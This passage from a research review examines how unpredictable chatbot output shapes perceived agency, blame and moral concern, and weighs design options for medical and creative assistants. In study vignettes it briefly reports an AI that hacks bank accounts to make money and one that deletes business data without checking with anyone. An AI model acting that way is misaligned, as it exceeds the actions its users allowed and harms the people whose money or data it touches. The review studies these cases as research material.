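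Gray and colleagues build a much bolder theory on this link. They argue that people understand every wrong act as an intentional agent making a victim suffer, and that people who see only the agent or only the victim tend to infer the other. If so, harm alone could make people see an agent behind a chatbot's mistake, as losing seemed to make people see one in Morewedge's money games.

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) accept that mind perception is central to moral judgement but think the theory's most controversial claims are almost certainly wrong. Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) object that people also condemn acts that harm nobody or involve no obvious agency, and they prefer an approach that starts from the person being judged. These objections weaken the theory more than the claim that blame rises with perceived agency, which can be true even if blame also depends on other things.

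Blame also depends on intention. As Gray and colleagues note, people assign more blame for deliberate harm than for accidental harm. A user may think that an erratic chatbot makes choices and still regard its latest error as an accident. Unpredictability could therefore raise blame by making the chatbot seem more capable of choosing, and lower it by making the error seem unintended.

### Predicting an enemy

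The inference also holds only if unpredictability affects perceived agency more than perceived experience. The best evidence for this comes from *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, in which Waytz and Young asked Americans about foreign countries. In each of four experiments, they gave some participants the goal of predicting or outsmarting a rival country and others the goal of friendly relations with it.

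In the first experiment (77 people), participants ranked six mental capacities of an imaginary enemy by how much they mattered for the goal. In the second (224 people), they divided $100 million among teams studying such capacities. In the third (306 people), they imagined a trade war with China and judged how far China deserved blame and punishment, and how far it deserved moral concern or was a victim. In the fourth (218 people in the main analysis), they rated Iran's mind.

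| | Goal of prediction | Goal of friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of agency (1 = most important) | 2.40 | 3.01 |
| Share of money for studying agency | 66% | 60% |
| China's responsibility (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| China's claim to concern (1–7) | 3.54 | 3.93 |
| Iran's agency (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.31 |
| Iran's experience (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.63 |

People who wanted to predict the country paid more attention to its agency relative to its experience. But in the first two measures, participants could rank or fund agency higher only by ranking or funding experience lower. When participants rated the two separately in the fourth experiment, agency ratings hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.65). Experience ratings differed more, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

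Participants whose goal was to predict China showed significantly less moral concern for it than those who wanted its friendship (p = 0.004), but they did not blame it significantly more (p = 0.19). The study had no group without a goal, so wanting to predict China may have reduced concern, or wanting its friendship may have increased it. Participants' focus on agency or experience did not predict their moral judgements, so the study does not show that the goals affected those judgements by changing that focus.

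These results better fit a weaker version of the inference, in which the desire to predict something widens the gap between blame and moral concern mostly by keeping concern low. Applying even this version to chatbots also requires assuming that an erratic chatbot makes people want to predict it, as a hostile state does, and that people judge a machine the way they judge a country of people.

### Responsibility and concern for real AI systems

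Ladak and colleagues had 975 participants rate the minds of 26 entities and answer questions about morality. Two questions measured what the researchers call moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Two more measured moral concern by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much concern it deserves.

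Participants gave the AI systems more responsibility than concern. On moral agency, Tesla's self-driving car scored 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. On moral concern, every AI system scored below an ant. The highest-scoring AI system was Jennie, a robot puppy, at 36.

Perceived agency can't explain all of this. Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest perceived agency of the 14 AI systems but the third-lowest moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people respond to the harm a system could do, such as a car killing someone. They also suggest that when a system's decisions are hard to predict, people are unsure who is responsible for the result and hold whatever seems closest to the cause responsible. Unpredictability could then increase blame without leading people to attribute a mind to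 the system, though the study did not test this.

The usual link between mind and morality also held less well for AI systems. Among the 12 other entities, each extra point of perceived agency was associated with 0.42 points more moral agency, and experience made almost no difference, as the usual link implies. Among the AI systems, the figures were 0.28 for agency and 0.26 for experience. In a model that included all 26 entities, the figures for the AI systems were 0.36 and 0.10, so how far they depart from the usual pattern depends on the analysis. Experience predicted moral concern about twice as strongly as agency did (0.43 and 0.20 among the AI systems).

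Suppose these correlations are causal and unpredictability raises a chatbot's perceived agency by 10 points. Based on the figures for AI systems alone, moral agency would rise by 2.8 points and moral concern by 2.0. If unpredictability also raised perceived experience by 5 points, moral agency and moral concern would both rise by about 4. The predicted difference between blame and concern would therefore disappear if people took erratic behaviour as even a slight sign of feeling.

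### An assistant that changes its own goals

People seem to infer that an AI can feel when it acts independently. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, then stops its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stays off until someone turns it on. Other versions described Corion either as sentient, for instance enjoying the breeze, or as unable to feel anything.

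The autonomous Corion probably seemed less predictable, since it changed its goal without being asked. But it differed in other ways, such as its independence from people, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of unpredictability.

The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy. The autonomous Corion scored about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale of perceived sentience, though the description concerned its independence and goals. People who read about it also more strongly supported treating AI systems well (by 0.44 standard deviations) and thought AI was more harmful (by 0.28 standard deviations).

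The largest experiment (1,451 people) tested all four combinations of the descriptions. Describing AI as either autonomous or sentient raised moral concern, and describing it as both added little. Only the autonomy description made AI seem more harmful.

These results count against the idea that a machine acting on its own attracts blame but no concern. They don't refute it, because Pauketat and colleagues did not measure blame, and their questions on concern and harm were about AI in general. The story may also have invited sympathy. In the first experiment, all participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This treatment may seem crueller if Corion has plans of its own.

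### Who gets the blame when something goes wrong

Some people blame AI systems for harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user and judged the harm more foreseeable for the system. The user presumably didn't expect the hacking, but all participants read the same story, so the result can't show whether the surprise affected their judgments.

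Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself.

About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". That juror may have been reacting to the surprise, the size of the loss or the missing safeguard.

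The researchers then told jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with the same division in the manuscript case each redistributed the system's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
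| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all the system's fault to the company. Juror B scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. In 73% of the 97 judgements that had assigned fault to the system, at least some of that fault moved to the victim or the user. In 27%, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than proportional scaling would give them. Blaming the system can therefore reduce an injured person's compensation, because a victim who bears more of the fault may receive less.

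Jurors who saw more mind in AI did not blame it much more. The system's share of fault had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither was statistically significant. This is a weak test of the usual link between perceived mind and blame, because jurors rated the minds of the AI systems they used in daily life, and 66% gave those systems zero on both questions about experience.

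Unpredictability could also affect court judgments more directly. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors that fault depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. One juror later cut the victim's share of fault in the manuscript case from 20% to nothing because the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. If jurors reason the same way about erratic AI, they may excuse users and victims who could not have seen the error coming, and may be harder on a company that knew its system was erratic. But the experiment did not vary how erratic the systems were.

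Hidden reasoning differs from unpredictable output, though people may confuse the two. A vending machine, for example, is easy to predict but doesn't explain anything. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system more when its decision led to a patient's death, but whether the system could explain its decisions had no detectable effect on their reactions.

### A partner that chose at random

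In one experiment, people played a money game against machines that really were unpredictable. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 48 people in Japan who played ten rounds with a person, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything.

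Every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. A participant who always asked for more would have earned 340 yen, while one who predicted every move could have earned 520. The researchers had told participants that the average was 500, so everyone seemed to have done badly, in large part because the partners' moves were unpredictable.

Even so, participants held themselves more responsible for the low reward than the robot (4.33 compared with 3.02 out of 7). Those who saw more agency in the robot tended to hold it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43), which reverses the usual link between agency and responsibility. Participants who saw more experience in the robot tended to hold it more responsible (0.34).

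Kawai and colleagues think this happened because nobody could tell who had caused the bad result. Their agency score included memory and planning, and someone who thinks a robot is good at these may conclude that the mistake was her own. Similarly, a chatbot user who gets a strange answer could decide that she worded the question badly. In the bank-hacking story, by contrast, it was clear what the system had done. The usual link may therefore hold only when people already agree on who caused the harm. Since all three partners were equally random, the game can't show whether randomness changed anyone's judgement.

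### Perceived and actual moral status

All these experiments measured people's beliefs about a machine, and those beliefs may be wrong. Gray and colleagues' theory, for example, requires only that people perceive an agent and a victim, whether or not either exists.

Unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral status. Nobody can foresee a random number generator's next number, but the generator has no interests, so nothing that happens to it can be good or bad for it. A dog that waits by its bowl at six every evening is much easier to predict, but it can suffer.

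Many ethical theories make moral status depend on subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had such experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Both groups were unsure whether people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience, with a median of 60%. The survey is more than two years old and measures opinion, so it can't establish whether any system feels anything.

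### Taking surprise as a sign of feeling

A user who takes surprising replies as signs of feeling can become very confident on almost no evidence. Suppose she first thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot can feel, and assumes that a chatbot with feelings would surprise her twice as often as one without. One surprising reply should raise her estimate to about 10%. Ten surprising replies, if she counts each as separate evidence, should raise it to 98%. But sampling produces surprises whether or not the chatbot feels anything. If surprises are equally common in both cases, her estimate should stay at 5% however many she sees.

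Striking replies also spread more easily than dull ones. If a chatbot complains of loneliness in one reply out of 100 and a million people ask it the same question, about 10,000 of them will read the complaint. Most of them will never see the replies that don't include it, and those who share the complaint online may make it look typical.

Dreksler and colleagues mention misplaced attachment and misallocated resources among the risks of wrongly attributing experience to AI systems. Someone who thinks a chatbot chose to hurt her may also blame the chatbot and overlook the company that built it.

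### Dismissing a system because its output is sampled

A system could have interests even if random numbers help to choose its words. The model computes its scores before a token is chosen, so choosing at random instead of always picking the top token wouldn't change whether that computation involved any feeling.

Sampling makes a chatbot's statements about itself less informative. If five replies out of ten to the same question describe distress and five describe contentment, no single reply is good evidence of what, if anything, the chatbot feels. That is a reason to look for other evidence, such as the technical indicators of experience that some researchers have proposed. Dreksler and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions. Both groups in their survey wanted more certainty than that, about 60% confidence on average,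 before giving a system any moral consideration.

People may also deny that something has a mind because it is convenient to do so. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than those who ate cashews. Someone who wants to use a chatbot without worrying about it may be just as ready to accept that it is only drawing random numbers.

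## What should designers do about unpredictability?

Designers can make an assistant's answers vary less, show users how much they vary, or explain why they vary. The best choice depends largely on whether the user wants a fact or an idea. Researchers have tested several of these options for their effect on reliance, but hardly any for their effect on perceived agency or moral concern.

Suppose a woman asks a medical-information assistant how much of a drug her father should take each day. The usual dose is 1,000 mg, but his kidneys work poorly, so he should take 500 mg. She doesn't mention his kidneys, and the assistant doesn't ask. It answers 1,000 mg on Monday and 500 mg when she asks again on Tuesday. If she repeated the question many times, it would give the wrong dose 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time.

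Real chatbots have varied at least this much. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients with failing kidneys. Six investigators each questioned every chatbot, and each also questioned one chatbot three times in fresh browser sessions. In the table's last column, 100% means the highest daily dose was twice the lowest, as in the invented case.

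| Chatbot | Agreement with published advice | Pairs of repeated answers that matched | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 50% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 50% | 263% |
| Claude | 69% | 8% | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 17% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 25% | 248% |

The chatbots tested were the versions available between July and September 2025, so current models may do better. Only one person repeated the questions for each chatbot, and specialists often accept a range of doses for such patients. But in the worst case the highest dose was eleven times the lowest, which is wider than any reasonable range.

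### Reducing variation in factual tasks

Developers can store an answer and reuse it, generate several answers and return the most common one, or have the assistant copy figures from a reference work. Users then get the same answer as their colleagues, and a developer who finds an error can correct it for everyone. OpenEvidence, a chatbot trained on medical literature, cited real sources in all 18 of its answers and was the most accurate and least variable chatbot in the table. This suggests relying on sources helps, though OpenEvidence may differ from the others in many ways.

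Designers can't make a system predictable just by setting its temperature to zero, which removes the random draw from how it picks words. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on web-research and customer-service tasks, running each model five times per task with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

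Under their measure, a consistent system need not be accurate. If a system succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A system that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The assistant in the dosage case has p = 0.3 and scores 0.16. If its developer makes it always return its most common answer, 1,000 mg, its consistency rises to 1 but its accuracy on this question falls from 30% to zero.

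Users also lose the warning that conflicting answers give them. Suppose 100 people in the woman's position each ask the assistant on two days. Of those who get two different answers, 80% ask a pharmacist, who tells them the right dose. Everyone else follows the first answer. The table shows how many end up with the wrong dose, depending on which dose the assistant favours.

| | Answers vary | Always the most common answer |
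|---|---|---|
| Right dose in 70% of draws | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong dose in 70% of draws | 53 | 100 |

Removing variation helps with questions that the assistant usually gets right and does harm with the rest. At these rates, it reduces the total number of wrong doses only if the assistant favours the right dose on more than 78% of such questions. The threshold would be 50% if nobody asked twice, but it is higher because differing answers warn users who do. The 80% figure is probably too generous, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted them.

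Better models may not solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. Across nine open models, errors that changed between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but errors that stayed the same did not. A method that looks for disagreement between samples was good at catching the changing errors. For one Llama model answering science questions, it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time. For the unchanging errors, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) also reports no effective method for making a model both self-consistent and accurate.

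Medical chatbots can have the same problem. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots about the medicines of 100 elderly patients, then asked again eight days later. Overall quality scores did not change significantly, and even the best were too low for clinical use. But an average can stay the same while individual answers get better and worse. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared answers one by one after two weeks and found the same accuracy rating only 67% of the time.

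How much consistency a task needs also depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. A woman who asks an AI about her father's pills can check the answer with a pharmacist, but she has no such chance if the system fills his pill dispenser itself.

### Keeping variation where users want ideas

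Someone looking for a café name gains nothing from getting the same list every time. Hambrick and colleagues accept that variable output may suit creative and exploratory work. For such work, Rabanser and colleagues would let developers omit the part of the team's consistency score that covers the steps an agent takes. These arguments are sensible, but neither team tested them on users.

Asking for several ideas in one reply is usually better than generating several separate replies. If a model suggests the name "The Daily Grind" in 40% of its replies, at least two out of five separate replies will include it about 66% of the time. When the model writes five names in one reply, the earlier names are part of the text it works from, so it can avoid repeating them. This also works on models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

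More ideas take more effort to sort through. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which seeing several suggestions at once helped writers find ideas but could also tire them.

Many requests mix ideas with facts. A host who wants dinner ideas for a guest with a nut allergy would like different dishes each week, but needs the same correct answer every time they ask whether a particular dish contains nuts. In the dosage case, the assistant could vary its tips for remembering to take the tablets or the questions it suggests asking the pharmacist, but it should always give the same dose, provided that dose is right.

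### Showing several answers, or where they agree

Designers can have an assistant generate several answers at once to show users how its output varies. In a study by Swoopes and colleagues, some participants used ten replies to cross-check the model. Conflicting passages have also made people somewhat less willing to adopt an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Leaving users to pick the best answer themselves is risky. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one of them objectively better. Many trusted the worse one more when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Users could easily trust a confident "1,000 mg once a day with breakfast" over a careful paragraph about kidney function.

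Counting votes would not help the woman either, because about seven in ten answers would give the wrong dose. A summary could do better if it gave the reason for the disagreement. For instance, it could explain that the answers all recommend one dose a day, but the amount differs because some are meant for people with healthy kidneys. She could then say whether hers are healthy. A summary of only the points of agreement would not tell her that the amount depends on her kidneys.

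Comparing different models may catch errors that asking one model repeatedly would miss. One Qwen model gave the same wrong answer every time to some questions, and a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. The Llama model may still have been wrong on others, so a disagreement between models would give the user a reason to check the answer but wouldn't show which model to believe.

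### Marking doubt where it is informative

A warning is useful only if it singles out the doubtful answers. In the dosing study by Hambrick and colleagues, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 answers and ChatGPT in none, although ChatGPT's doses varied most. Neither pattern would help a doctor tell a good answer from a bad one, though Claude's might make her warier of all its answers.

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated on both the customer-service and web research tasks, but were better at separating successes from failures only on the customer-service tasks.

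Refusing to answer is a stronger way to express doubt, but refusals can vary too. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked Gemini each question three times, and it sometimes refused once or twice and answered the other times. A patient who got a refusal could ask again and might take the eventual answer as a sign that Gemini was certain.

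For the woman's question, a developer could generate several answers in the background and mark only the part where they disagree. "The amount depends on how well his kidneys work, which I don't know" is better than a general warning because the user learns what to find out. Many people accept a wrong answer even when the warning is well placed. If the model repeated a falsehood in every answer, the falsehood would be unmarked, and users might trust it more.

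### Explaining how answers vary

A short explanation could tell users that the system chooses its words partly at random, so a different answer on another day is not necessarily a correction. Without it, the woman might assume that Tuesday's dose replaces Monday's, and this time she would be right only by luck. The explanation might also make users less likely to see an odd reply as a decision, though this has not been tested.

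Knowing how a system works can make people less careful with it. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the software filters them. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

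People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made them too confident in it.

The result gives designers a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other participants. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but a study of 48 people could easily miss one. The longer video also mainly explained how the assistant works, and an explanation of how it fails might have a different effect.

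Reinecke and colleagues propose that kind of explanation for students. A teacher would describe how chatbots work and why they make things up, then present an AI-generated analysis of *Hamlet* and point out that one of the scenes it discusses doesn't exist. The idea comes from research on misinformation, where similar exercises have made people harder to mislead, but Reinecke and colleagues have not tested it on chatbot users. A medical assistant could do something similar by showing new users two conflicting answers to an old question, along with the correct answer.

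Explanations can also spoil an experience that people enjoy. Yun and colleagues suggest making explanations available on demand, because revealing their companion chatbot's hidden strategies left some participants feeling empowered and others disenchanted. That seems reasonable for a companion, but it is less suitable for the woman asking about the drug, who has no reason to request an explanation unless she has noticed a conflict.

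### Asking a question instead of guessing

The assistant could have avoided the problem by asking whether the father had kidney trouble. A clarifying question removes the variation that arises when the assistant fills in missing facts differently each time. It also makes the answer more likely to fit the user, though it can make the user less careful.

In the most detailed test, *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference the person had not yet stated. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation that followed their answers.

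Each person received three recommendations. One met all the requirements, and the other two each failed to meet one. For example, a person might need a smart lock installed within a week and prefer to fit it without help. A faulty recommendation would be a lock they could fit themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
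| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty recommendations, so people became more willing to accept any recommendation. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. A designer who measured only trust and satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the additional faulty recommendations that people accepted.

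Most of the extra errors were in the parts that the assistant had asked about. People who answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43% of recommendations with a fault elsewhere. Answering a question may have made the matter feel settled, or people may have accepted the recommendation because it visibly followed their choice. Zheng and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations.

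The researchers also fixed the number of faulty recommendations in advance, so the experiment could not capture the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is to reduce that number. At the observed rates, questions would have to reduce faulty answers by more than a quarter for users to accept fewer of them overall. In the dosage case, a question about kidneys could easily do that, since the missing fact causes the wrong answer. But if the assistant then adjusted the dose by the wrong amount, the woman might be less likely to notice because she had just discussed his kidneys.

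She would also have a harder task than the participants, who could find each fault by rereading their list of requirements. In the researchers' pilot study of 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the source.

Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the system has checked, running extra checks on the parts it asked about, or asking users afterwards to compare the answer with their needs. They have not tested these remedies. For a drug dose, it might be most useful to state that the figure assumes a particular level of kidney function and that a pharmacist should confirm it.

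### Keeping the assistant's manner stable

An assistant can also surprise people by being warm one day and curt the next, or by changing its style after an update. Designers can specify its basic manner in its instructions, test new versions on old conversations and announce changes. Support for these measures comes mostly from general theories of trust and from the gadget and robot experiments, in which unpredictable behaviour made people more inclined to attribute minds to machines.

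The closest study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), let 60 people adjust a chatbot's traits using eight sliders, including engagement, decency, neuroticism and instability. Each person discussed work stress, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich and a difficult team project. They set all the sliders at the start of each conversation and could then move one after each exchange.

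Participants' average trust in automated agents in general was 3.57 before the study, and their average trust in this chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. The difference is statistically reliable, but it doesn't show that an adjustable personality increases trust, because the two scores measure different things and, despite the paper's title, no group used a chatbot with a fixed personality. Such a chatbot might have scored just as high if it gave equally good advice.

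The slider settings are more informative. People changed engagement and decency the least, and neuroticism, subservience and instability the most. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that designers should guarantee engagement, decency and helpfulness by default and let users adjust the rest. Participants also wanted to know what a combination of settings would do before trying it, and a quarter said moving the sliders had little effect. Labels or ready-made personalities would help users predict the results of their changes.

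A consistent tone would do little to help the woman who was told different doses on the two days. If the assistant sounded equally calm and certain both times, she might be less likely to notice the change. A consistent tone is therefore safest when the assistant also points out when the substance of its answers has changed. For example, if an update corrected its information about the drug, it should tell people who had been given the old answer.

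### Should designers add humanlike variation?

Some designers add variation, such as irregular pauses, visible edits or sudden changes of subject, to make a chatbot seem more human. The argument for this is that people find such systems more pleasant and easier to use. Participants in Zhou and Hu's experiment preferred the chatbot that paused and edited its text, and users of the slider chatbot described it as a friend or a guide. Reinecke and colleagues cite research in which some humanlike detail in teaching illustrations improved pupils' motivation and memory. But the most humanlike illustrations worked no better than the least humanlike ones, and the research did not test chatbots.

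The argument against this variation is that it misrepresents what the system is doing. For example, a random pause looks like thought and a random change of subject like boredom. Reinecke and colleagues worry that humanlike chatbots will make errors harder to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) warns that companies can use people's social responses to these systems to pressure them to comply. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), humanlike cues have become so normal in companion apps that designers may not see them as an ethical problem, even though the cues can encourage addictive use.

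Humanlike design had little average effect on trust in the large six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, so adding pauses may neither win much trust nor mislead most people. But a design with little average effect can still seriously harm a few users, and none of the experiments discussed here followed lonely or vulnerable people for months.

The objection that artificial cues deceive users applies even if their effect is small. If an assistant pauses for five seconds before answering "1,000 mg", a user may reasonably think it is checking something. If the pause is for show, it gives her a false reason to believe the answer. Medicine is a bad place for such cues because people already tend to overrate AI answers, as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports in its comparison of chatbots with doctors. The same pause does little harm in a game or a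 story, where users know the character is artificial and don't act on what it says. Varying the wording of a daily reminder is also easy to defend because it relieves boredom without implying anything false.

### Comparing the options

The table gives the most likely effect of each option. "Tested" means researchers have measured the outcome, or something close to it, with chatbots or similar AI assistants. For perceived agency, they usually measured how humanlike the system seemed. "Carried over" means the evidence comes from gadgets, robots, other software or descriptions of fictional AI. "Untested" means the prediction is based on reasoning alone.

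| Option | Perceived agency | Overreliance | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce variation in factual tasks | Lower (carried over) | Fewer errors if the model is usually right, but less warning of the rest (untested) | Little change (untested) |
| Keep variation for ideas | Slightly higher (carried over) | Little change, as there is often no wrong answer (untested) | Little change (untested) |
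| Show several answers or a summary | No clear change, in a very small study (tested) | Lower when answers conflict, but people also adopt fewer right answers (tested) | Unclear (untested) |
| Mark doubt where it is informative | Little or no change (tested) | Lower, but far from eliminated (tested) | Little change (untested) |
| Explain sampling | Lower, mainly for novices (untested) | Could rise if the explanation builds confidence (carried over) | Perhaps lower (untested) |
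| Ask a clarifying question | Perhaps higher, as people feel understood (untested) | Higher for the errors that remain (tested) | Unclear (untested) |
| Keep the manner stable | Lower (carried over) | Unclear (untested) | Little change (untested) |
| Add humanlike variation | Higher if it looks purposeful (tested) | Unclear, though average trust hardly changes (untested) | Perhaps higher if the system seems to act on its own (carried over) |
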